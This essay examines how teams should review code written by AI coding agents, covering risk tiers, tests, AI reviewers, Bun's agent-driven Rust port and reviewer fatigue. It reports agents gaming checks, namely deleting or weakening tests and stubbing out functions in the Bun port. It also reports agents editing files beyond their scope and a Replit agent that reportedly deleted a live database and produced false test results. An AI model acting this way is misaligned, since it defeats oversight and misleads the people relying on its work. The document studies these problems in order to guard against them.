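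OpenAI's team can correct mistakes easily because of what it builds. A bad change in a test version annoys colleagues and a few outside testers until the next version replaces it, whereas once a second refund has left the company, the shop has to ask its customer to return it. Lopopolo acknowledges that merging with so few obstacles would be irresponsible in a team with low throughput, that others should not expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody knows yet how the structure of such a codebase holds up over years. A commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, draws the more modest lesson that good tooling should direct human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

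OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells teams not to deploy AI-generated code that no human has reviewed and approved, and not to accept an AI system's approval as a substitute. OWASP's reasons are that agents often edit files nobody asked them to touch, that they sometimes make a failing check pass by deleting or weakening the test, and that tests written by the same agent as the code give no independent assurance. OWASP also wants every change to have a human owner, who can't excuse a fault by saying that the AI wrote it.

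OWASP's rule requires teams to review changes but doesn't give them more time to do it. The invented team could comply on paper by spending 18 minutes on each of its 100 changes, but properly reviewing only 60 of them might well protect its customers better. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said they do so less often.

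Debian is the volunteer project behind a widely used version of the Linux operating system. Its *General Resolution* (2026) asks for less than human review of every pull request, though Debian is often placed on OWASP's side of this dispute. Newman and colleagues, for example, cite both as requiring such review. Debian's developers voted in August on eight proposals, including a ban on AI-assisted contributions. In Debian's official count, 273 voters preferred a proposal to allow these contributions under conditions, while 111 preferred the ban. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reports that the overall winner was a third text, "Responsible Use of Generative AI".

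The winning text states that contributors should understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, because using a tool doesn't reduce their responsibility for their work. It doesn't require a second person to review the change, so it is easier to comply with than OWASP's rule but also weaker, because people who want a change accepted are not its most critical reviewers.

The two sides mostly have different software in mind. OpenAI's team can undo nearly any mistake the same day, while Debian's software runs on machines that Debian doesn't control. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how many serious faults remain after the automatic checks, how much harm those faults cause, and how many a reviewer would find. None of the four sources gives defect rates with and without human review.

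Most open-source projects don't seem to be following StrongDM. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in a sample of public projects had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. The opposite happened at the company that set out to double its pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that small choices in the analysis can reverse such trends, for example whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. For 40% of the agents' changes, that developer was the only person who examined them.

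### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule covers much of the ground between "always" and "never". A person should review a change when

chance of a serious defect × chance that review catches it × loss it would cause > cost of the review.

Suppose a half-hour review costs $50 and catches 30% of serious defects. For a change to an internal page, the team puts the chance of a serious defect at 1% and the loss at $500. Review would save 0.01 × 0.3 × $500, or $1.50 on average, so it isn't worth $50. For a change to the refund code, the team assumes a 2% chance of a $20,000 loss. Review would save $120 on average, so it is worth doing. With these figures, review is worth its cost when a change's expected loss without review is more than about $167.

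The review reduces the refund change's expected loss by $120, from $400 to $280, so most of the risk remains. A review can therefore pay for itself under the rule even if the change is still unsafe. The rule also supports using good automatic checks. Its formula should use the probability that a defect remains after those checks have run, so a test that halves this probability also halves the value of the review.

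If more changes pass the rule than the team has time to review, the team should start with those that have the largest expected saving per hour. It may also want to review a few that fail the rule, since the formula leaves out what colleagues learn by reading each other's changes. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

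The rule works badly for rare, enormous losses. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 million loss is an expected loss of only $100. A review that catches 30% of such faults saves $30 on average, so under the rule a team would skip it if it cost more than that. But expected loss is a poor guide when a single loss would close the company. A team that merges 100 such changes a week has about a 5% chance of that loss every year. It should decide in advance which disasters it won't risk and protect against those separately, regardless of the expected loss.

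The probabilities are also guesses. At 2%, the refund change deserves a review. At 0.5%, review saves only $30 on average, so the change goes through unread. An engineer can't tell 2% from 0.5% by intuition, and measuring the difference would take records of several hundred similar changes. People in a hurry will tend to guess low. They may also count only the company's loss, although the shops and their customers lose money too.

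Finally, the law or a contract may require a person's approval regardless of the odds.

### Sorting changes into risk tiers

Estimating three numbers for each of 100 changes a week is impractical, so teams sort changes into risk tiers and give every change in a tier the same amount of checking. Agarwal and colleagues expect this to shorten waits, whereas requiring a person to review every change lengthens them. They based their theory on developers' blog and Reddit posts and haven't tested it, but the queueing arithmetic supports it on this point.

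A detailed example comes from Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, who designed it for banks and other regulated businesses. The scheme looks at four features of a task:

- whether the code affects a function for which a regulator demands human oversight, such as approving credit
- how close it is to customers
- whether the company can undo the change without harming them
- how sensitive the data is

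Fixed rules then assign one of three tiers. The examples and times in the table are fictional ones from Kang's paper.

| Tier | Which changes | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strictest | Code for functions that need human oversight | Approves the approach before the agent writes any code, and later the deployment | Lower a bank's loan threshold (about 4 hours) |
| 2 | Code that customers use directly, or that supports them and either involves personal data or can't be undone | Approves the deployment | Add a date filter to a banking app (about 45 minutes) |
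| 3 | Other internal code | Steps in only if monitoring finds a problem | Make a build system retry failed steps (about 8 minutes) |

The last example is close to what the invented team asked for. Retrying a failed build step wastes a little computing time at worst, but retrying a refund can pay a customer twice, so code that looks almost the same can belong in different tiers.

Tier 2 would not have prevented the double refunds, because it requires only a person's approval before deployment, and a colleague had approved the invented team's change. Tier 1 might have prevented them, because a senior engineer reading the agent's plan before any code existed would have had a good chance to mention that every attempt must carry the same reference number. For changes like this one, reviewing the approach may help more than reviewing the finished code for longer.

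Kang's principle is that uncertainty should always lead to more oversight, but the published procedure doesn't quite follow it. It checks whether customers use the code directly before it checks how certain the classification is. An internal task with an uncertain classification therefore goes to tier 1, while an equally uncertain task that customers use directly stops at tier 2. Code one step away from a regulated function likewise goes to tier 1 if it is internal and to tier 2 if customers use it directly. A team that borrows the scheme should check for uncertainty and nearby regulated functions first.

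Kang estimates that the scheme would keep about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a range from 84% to 97%. No company has measured this. The 91% figure assumes that 70% of tasks fall into tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% fall into tier 2 and run at 85%, and 10% fall into tier 1 and run at 55%. The model also leaves out queues for review, so it would give the same estimate for a team with far too few reviewers.

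Kang and OWASP disagree about build pipelines. Kang puts a new automated build pipeline for a test environment in tier 3. OWASP counts build scripts, deployment settings and the files that instruct agents as security-critical, because many of them run automatically with extensive permissions, and says a person should review any AI-written change to them. OWASP has the better argument, because internal code can still have access to the passwords for the systems customers use.

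### Fitting the tiers to thirty hours

Suppose that of the invented team's 100 weekly changes, 60 are low-risk, such as corrections to help pages and internal reports, 30 affect what shops see on their screens, and 10 can move money. The team spends half an hour reviewing each of three randomly chosen low-risk changes and each of the 30 screen changes, and an hour on each of the 10 that can move money. That takes 1.5 + 15 + 10 = 26.5 hours, and the team has 30.

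The slack is only 3.5 hours, and it is gone if seven of the low-risk changes turn out to need half an hour each. Growth in the number of changes uses it up too. With the same mix and still only three samples, the team reaches its limit at 114 changes a week, nearly double the 60 it could handle without tiers. Waits will already be long as the team approaches that limit.

They have also left 57 changes a week that nobody reads, and the team can learn very little about them from three samples. Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its low-risk changes contain a serious defect. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no serious defect in *n* sampled changes would be 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. The team therefore needs about 300 samples with no serious defect, which takes 100 weeks at three a week. By then the agents and much of the code will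 have changed, so the early samples will no longer represent the team's current changes.

This also assumes that the reviewer recognises every serious defect in a sampled change. If reviewers catch only 30% of them, the team needs about 1,000 clean samples, which would take more than six years. Sampled changes therefore deserve slower and more careful reading than ordinary ones. Even a 1% rate is not very reassuring, since at 60 changes a week it allows about 31 serious defects a year.

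The team could use its 3.5 spare hours a week to review seven more samples, which would cut the 100 weeks to 30 but leave no slack. Or it could spend 150 hours once reviewing 300 low-risk changes it has already merged.

Sampling works much better for common problems. Suppose six of the 60 changes in the low-risk tier don't belong there. Three random draws a week have about a 72% chance of turning up at least one of them within four weeks, and about a 96% chance within ten. A few samples a week are therefore a good way to check whether the sorting works, but they are poor evidence that the unread code is sound.

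### How tiers go wrong

A change can land in the wrong tier because somebody classified the request instead of the code. "Retry failed refunds automatically, so that customers stop calling support" could pass for a small reliability improvement. Kang's scheme classifies tasks when they come in, before any code exists. But agents also edit files outside the task, and OWASP calls overlooking these edits the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. Kang does move a task to a stricter tier when its scope expands, but this works only if something detects the expansion. The team should classify each change again once the code exists, based on the files it touches, and keep the stricter result. Even this will fail if the list of sensitive files is out of date. Kang acknowledges that the scheme does not protect against information that is wrong but confidently held.

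Engineers can also get around the tiers by splitting a change. If changes of under 100 lines count as low-risk, an engineer can ask an agent to deliver 400 lines as five small pull requests and avoid the stricter review, which leaves customers with the risk. This can happen without bad intentions, since small changes are easier to read and good engineers have always broken up big ones. In the invented case, one pull request could add a function that creates reference numbers, a second could add a setting for the number of attempts, and a third could connect the two to the refund code. Only the third looks dangerous, and its reviewer would not see how the reference numbers are created. The remedy is to give every part the tier of the whole task, so that engineers can still split changes to make them clearer but can't lower the level of review by doing so.

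Deadlines do slower damage. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people are in a rush and "want an approval, they don't want a review". Suppose the invented team has promised the shops a new feature by Friday, and the head of engineering moves changes to the refund screens into the low-risk tier for a week. The team gets its review hours back immediately, and most likely nothing goes wrong. That is only weak evidence that the old tier was too strict, even though it looks like proof. If each change has a 2% chance of a serious defect, 20 of them in a row will be clean two times out of three.

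Kang deliberately makes it harder to move a type of task to a laxer tier than to a stricter one. A single anomaly or security incident moves it to a stricter tier at once. A team can move it to a laxer tier only after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the compliance department's consent. The asymmetry is right, but 20 deployments is a small sample, since 20 clean results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The compliance department's consent is probably the more useful condition, because the department isn't working to the team's deadline.

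A team can also track the share of changes in each tier. If the low-risk tier grows from 60% to 80% in a quarter while the team does the same kind of work, the team has loosened its rules, perhaps without meaning to.

### Who pays for review in open-source projects

In a company, the same employer pays the engineer who starts an agent and the colleague who reviews the result. An open-source project accepts proposals from strangers, and a stranger who saves an afternoon by using an agent may leave a volunteer with an evening of review. The expected-loss rule gives the stranger no reason to hold back, because the review takes up someone else's time.

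Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience in 31 countries. Most did not reject a pull request just because an AI system wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing automatic checks, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues call the absence of these things "reviewability debt", since the reviewer has to supply whatever the contributor left out. The findings rest on self-reports and reactions to hypothetical scenarios, and people may describe themselves as more even-handed than they are when many pull requests are waiting.

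Newcomers may also be harmed. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than expected from the researchers' estimated trend. A maintainer who can't tell careful beginners from careless ones will turn away some of both.

The Debian developers who proposed the ban had the same worry. They argued that newcomers who submit AI output burn out their reviewers and don't learn enough to replace the ones who leave. Their proposal lost, and the winning text only encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI. A maintainer therefore still has only the change itself to judge by, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out. However, Debian does expect anyone who plans a large batch of automated changes to seek agreement first, which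 limits how many changes arrive for review, the most important thing to control when the queue is close to capacity.

Other projects put conditions on the contributor. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required some human involvement.

Part of this also applies in companies, where work shifts to the reviewer too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of developers said that authors who can't explain their own changes have become more common, while 26% said less common. The developers' highest-ranked remedy was for authors to go through a change with an AI reviewer, and fix what it finds, before asking a colleague to look. If that shortened the invented team's average review from 30 minutes to 25, its 30 hours a week would cover 72 reviews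 instead of 60, but authors would spend some of their own time on the AI review.

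## Setting up automatic checks and knowing what they miss

With good automatic checks, the hypothetical team can spend more of its 30 review hours looking for other faults, but each kind of check catches only certain mistakes.

### Types and static analysis

The first checks on a change are done by programs that read the code without running it. A type is the kind of value a piece of code handles, such as a date or an amount of money, and a type checker rejects code that uses one kind where another belongs. Static analysis tools look for known patterns of error, such as using a file after closing it. Google added one of these tools, FindBugs, to its review process long before coding agents existed, and developers resolved more than 1,000 issues as a result, according to Kamalı and colleagues.

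These checks usually finish within seconds or minutes. A good type checker can rule out a class of mistakes for every possible input, which tests can rarely do. The drawbacks are false alarms and the work of describing the types.

Well-formed code can still be wrong. In the invented refund change, the retry code creates a new reference number for each attempt. The new number has the same type as the old one, so a type checker accepts it. The team could have set up its types so that only the refund record can create a reference number, and the type checker would then have rejected the retry code. An agent might loosen that rule to get its code accepted, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice that change than one odd line in the retry code.

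### Tests that already exist

Next, the pipeline runs the tests the team has collected from earlier work, which check that certain things that used to work still do. Running them takes computer time, and somebody has to update them whenever the team deliberately changes the software's behaviour. They miss whatever nobody thought to test. None of the invented team's tests compared the reference numbers of two attempts, so they all passed.

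Agents need these tests most when they work on the same code for a long time. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models on 100 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a later version. People had taken an average of 233 days and 71 commits to get from one to the other. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, then a second agent changes the code, and they repeat this up to 20 times. The published benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

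Most of the models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. This is a demanding measure, because breaking one test in any round counts as a failure. If an agent has a 93% chance of getting through one round without breaking anything, its chance of getting through 20 is 0.93^20, or about 23%. A pipeline with the same tests would have blocked these faults before users saw them. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and all the models in the paper date from March 2026 or earlier.

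Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with human-written code. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the human code on Pylint, a static analysis tool that mostly scores style, but all 20 did worse on an index that penalises complicated logic. A team that checks only style could therefore think its code is improving while it is getting harder to change.

### Tests written for the change

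An agent usually submits new tests along with its code. These tests can show that the code does what the agent intended, but not that the intention was right. In the invented case, the retry code passed its tests because the agent wrote both on the mistaken assumption that the bank always replies.

An agent writes new tests in minutes, so most of the time spent on them goes to people reading them. The pipeline, rather than the agent, should run the tests and report the results. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes an incident at Replit, a coding platform, in which an agent reportedly deleted a live database and produced false test results.

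Tests that someone else wrote are better evidence, but maintainers still reject many changes that pass them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI model a real problem from an open-source project. As Epoch AI explains, it then runs tests that should go from failing to passing and others that should keep passing. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to judge 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

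Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency by the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. After the adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code was faulty. The agents got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could have responded to comments. The newest model in the comparison is now a year old, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

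Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 82 of them (59.4%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. In a July 2026 audit of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. For example, a test may require an exact error message that wasn't in the task description.

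METR's maintainers disagreed with a rejection much less often, in only 1 of the 27 problems they checked. But the maintainers judged particular changes that agents had submitted, while OpenAI examined the tests and chose problems that models often failed. In a team, a test that is too strict wastes time. It may also lead an agent to spoil good code in order to pass, or lead a person to switch the test off.

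### Automated review

An AI reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but a review that finds nothing guarantees very little because the team doesn't know what the reviewer considered.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. Among suggestions about defects, developers adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and 330 from people, perhaps because people more often describe a defect without writing the fix.

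AI reviewers found many things worth changing, but developers had to read about six suggestions for each one they adopted. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had not adopted and found that the suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of them. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, which suggests the comment was still useful.

AI reviewers also asked fewer questions. More than 95% of their comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects, while 31% of human comments on human-written code asked about its purpose or context. Trying to answer a question such as "Why does each attempt get a new reference number?" would probably have exposed the refund fault. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance report more minor issues but don't report a larger number of severe ones. The newest AI reviewers may be better at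 both asking questions and finding severe issues.

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that code meets a written specification for every possible input. Few teams use formal proofs for ordinary software, because someone has to state the specification exactly and often simplify the code to make a proof feasible. Navneet and Chandra say such methods are often too slow for large AI models, but a retry rule is far smaller than those models.

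For a problem this small, a program called a model checker can go through everything that might happen. Suppose an engineer on the invented team gives it a description of a bank whose replies can get lost, and the rule that the bank must pay each refund at most once. It checks all 63 possible histories and finds that 52 break the rule. With the old code, which kept one reference number for all attempts, it finds no violations.

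But if the engineer describes the bank as the agent imagined it, with a reply to every request, the model checker goes through only six histories and proves the faulty code safe. The proof is valid but doesn't cover the real bank, which sometimes fails to reply.

### Why two checks can miss the same fault

Suppose the invented team's tests miss 20 of every 100 serious defects, and so does its automated reviewer. The number that get past both depends on how far these are the same 20:

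chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed.

| The second check | Misses, out of all 100 defects | Misses, out of the 20 that the tests missed | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Equally good, with similar blind spots | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Weaker but independent | 50 | 10 | 10 |

In both of the first two rows, the reviewer catches 80% of defects when measured on its own. But the independent reviewer catches 16 of the 20 defects that the tests missed, while the one with similar blind spots catches only 6. Even a reviewer that misses half of all defects would help the team more than the one with similar blind spots, as long as its misses are independent of the tests' misses.

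A check by the same model that wrote the code probably belongs in the second row, because its training tends to make it fill a gap in a request with the same assumption each time. If one model wrote the invented refund code, its tests and its review, the team had three approvals but little more evidence than a single approval would have provided.

In some projects, AI agents review agent-written code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations of this kind, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only reviewers of 58% of the agent-written pull requests that had any recorded review. People may have read some of those without leaving a comment.

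The 70% overlap in the example is an assumption, but a team can measure its own. It can put 100 old faults back into a copy of the code, one at a time, and record which checks catch each one. The result will somewhat overstate how many faults the checks catch, because the test includes only faults that somebody eventually found.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best evidence so far that good checks can make great speed possible is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He was the only engineer supervising them. The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which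 owns Bun and makes the model he used.

Many of Bun's crashes came from using memory after releasing it, or from releasing it twice. He chose Rust because its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects both mistakes in most code written in it. About 4% of the new code is in sections that switch off some of this protection, largely because Bun still relies on libraries written in other languages.

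Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. The first attempt to compile the translated code produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of tasks.

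Some agents removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones. Others defended their workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both habits stopped within hours.

Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests with 1.4 million individual comparisons. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He says nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

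These tests let him accept code that no person could have read in 11 days, but they could not show that Bun behaved the same in situations they didn't cover. By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team has fixed. One occurred because somebody had put a necessary step inside a check that runs in every version of a Zig program but is removed from the release version of a Rust program. The development version worked, but the release version skipped the step. Another came from a temporary value of 64 where the old code had used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

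Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, reasonably asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust these tests to catch the faults in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old code. The tests can't show that Bun is free of faults, but they were only meant to detect differences between the old and new programs. The agents also had the old code as an exact description of what each new line should do. Most work on new features has no such description, so the 11 days are weak evidence of how fast agents could safely build something that nobody has specified yet.

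Later reports on the port are favourable but limited. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on Bun, repeated a test that made the old version use more and more memory. The old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while an early Rust version stayed at around 118 megabytes through 4,096 rounds. In July, Willison found traces of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, so many people were already running it. The Bun team released it to everyone on 20 August, in *Bun 1.4* (2026), and says the release fixes more than 2,900 issues, but that figure covers all work since the previous major release, not just the port. None of these reports compares the number of faults before and after the port.

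In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating such a rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely robust tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. The invented team may have the engineer, but its tests are not robust enough because the bank always replies in them.

### Making checks more independent

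Somebody who has read the request and the bank's documentation, but not the new code, can write the tests for a change. Bun's tests were independent in this way, since they existed before the port and the translating agents had no part in writing them. Independent tests can still miss problems. In METR's comparison, the people who wrote the SWE-bench tests were also independent of the agents, yet maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed. Neither case measures how many more faults independent tests catch than tests written by the code's author. If a second agent writes tests after reading only "Retry failed refunds automatically", it may also fill the gaps in that sentence the same way the first agent did.

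There is less evidence for using a different model as the reviewer. Only 56 of the agent-on-agent conversations that Zhong and colleagues found involved two different agents, too few to show whether it helps. Sumner's reviewers were copies of the same model that saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it. They still caught serious memory errors in code that the compiler had accepted, so reviewing without the earlier reasoning seems to help a model catch some errors it would otherwise miss. But a reviewer that sees only the change can't check it against what the customer asked for. A team could easily put old faults back into the code and see whether a different model finds more of them than a second copy of the original.

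A team can also state a property that must always hold and have a program generate thousands of situations in which it might fail. The Bun team has done this since the port with its parsers, the parts of the program that read code and data files. The generator has run them 100 billion times, which has led to about 15 pull requests fixing code that had already passed all the tests. This is good evidence that the method works for simple properties that apply to almost any software, such as "the program never crashes".

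The invented team needs to check a property specific to its business, that the bank never pays the same refund twice. If the stand-in bank can lose replies, and the program picks each of the 63 histories with equal probability, a single random history exposes the fault 83% of the time. Three in a row all miss it about once in 190 tries. If an engineer spends an hour writing down the property and the ways a bank can fail, the team gives up two of its 60 weekly reviews and gets a check that runs on every later change to the refund code.

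## Making human review a real judgement

A check for double refunds covers a problem that somebody has already thought of. The invented team depends on its reviewers to catch everything else, such as a change that solves the wrong problem. Even before agents existed, it was hard to tell how much reviewers catch.

### What reviewers found before agents

Much of the early research took place at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 people there review code in 2012, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code and led to better solutions. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not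 Find Bugs*, reported that about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect and at least half were about maintainability.

The title of that paper claims more than the figure supports. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post from Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments that concern defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments in a week, and 15 of them each point to a different defect. The reviewers caught 75% of the defects if the code contained 20, but only 10% if it contained 150.

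In open-source projects, also before agents were in use, McIntosh and colleagues linked low participation in review to more defects after release, an outcome closer to what customers care about. This doesn't show that low participation causes defects, because code that nobody wants to discuss may be neglected in other ways too. But it gives a team some reason to care whether its reviewers take part in the discussion or merely approve the change.

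### Why attention fades when most changes look right

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output less scrutiny than it deserves. A person may overlook a fault because the system raised no alarm, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. One developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI review comments make no sense but look plausible, so people follow them and introduce new problems.

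This can happen without anyone being lazy. Suppose 2% of the invented team's payment changes contain a serious defect. An engineer who approves them all unread will be right 49 times out of 50. On most days, the only visible difference between reading a change carefully and not reading it is that reading takes half an hour. When she lets a defect through, she may not hear about it for weeks. Because serious defects are rare, she also gets very little practice at finding them. Psychologists have seen something similar in laboratory search tasks, where people tend to miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare.

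Better agents make this problem harder. If only 0.2% of changes had a serious defect, approving every change unread would be right 499 times out of 500. The remaining defects would also be harder to see, because agents usually produce tidy code that passes its tests, whereas careless human work often looks careless. People who answer an agent's repeated permission prompts face the same problem.

Reviewers also can no longer rely on who wrote a change to decide how closely to read it. They used to read a trusted colleague's work more lightly than a beginner's. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's code, because he can't tell how much of it the author has thought about.

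### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 at the same company. The table shows some of the survey's results. The last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, and respondents not counted in either column saw no change.

| What the reviewer experienced | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
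|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A less thorough review than they wanted to give | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| An author who could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| A description without the context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |

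Descriptions of code changes have improved, while authors have become less able to explain those changes. Both can happen at once because an agent can write a good description of code its user has never read. A clear description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change, but reviewers can no longer rely on it.

Review has also become more tiring. In the survey, 56% agreed that it drains them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% agreed that they have less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed.

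Most respondents liked using AI for review. Seventy-eight percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made the quality worse. Sixty-eight percent said it had made their reviews faster, and 11% said slower. But more contact with AI review was not associated with less trouble keeping up on any of four measures. One reason could be that overloaded people are more likely to use AI review. Another could be that people spend the time it saves reviewing more changes.

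The survey can't show that reviews got better. 54% of respondents said that AI review failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient because they had relied on AI. Respondents had found ways, such as giving the AI team-specific instructions, to deal with most of the problems of AI review, but they offered none for overreliance.

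All these figures are perceptions, since nobody measured how thorough the reviews were before or after. Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people, of whom 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the survey. Overloaded reviewers may have been especially keen to answer, or too busy to. The questions about change went to fewer people and got 242 to 317 answers per row of the table, so the margin of error is about six percentage points even if the respondents were typical.

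Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that agents repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents said both happened less often than before. Most interviewees reviewed far more than their colleagues, so a company that relies on averages may underestimate these problems among its most experienced reviewers.

### How developers check what agents produce

The first person who can review an agent's work is the one who asked for it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers set limits and standing instructions before an agent started, and they worked out plans with it. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of what they described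 was checking the finished code, for which they used several shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it went on to do.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know themselves. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier.

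The invented refund change would have got through all of these. The code retried up to five times, as planned, the tests passed, and the summary read well. An engineer who didn't know why the bank needs reference numbers would have had no reason to doubt the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to tools that produce too much for anyone to read. That view is reasonable for some work. One developer let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of code for a larger system. Problems start when people carry a habit from the demonstration over to the payments service. The interviews are more than a year old, and agents now take on longer tasks, so watching them work may be more useful now than it was for these 17 people.

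Corrections add to the review work. When an agent fixes one thing, it may change others, so developers felt they had to review everything again. Rahman and colleagues note that in the conversations Zhong and colleagues studied, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers the 33,596 agent-written pull requests to public projects from 2024 and 2025 that Kraishan followed for reverts. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and a human comment or review on only 16%. Projects differ a lot in how much they review any changes, so these figures alone don't show that people neglect agents' work. Within projects that received changes from both agents and people, a human took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's.

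But 26% of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on changes by people. If we leave out such instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. These still include remarks like "thanks". The study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. It also counted silent approvals as no review, so it may have missed some cases where people did judge the change.

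An instruction to an agent can also contain real judgement. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests gave guidance, including explanations of the project's conventions and context. In the invented case, the instruction "Keep the same reference number for every attempt" would have been an especially valuable comment.

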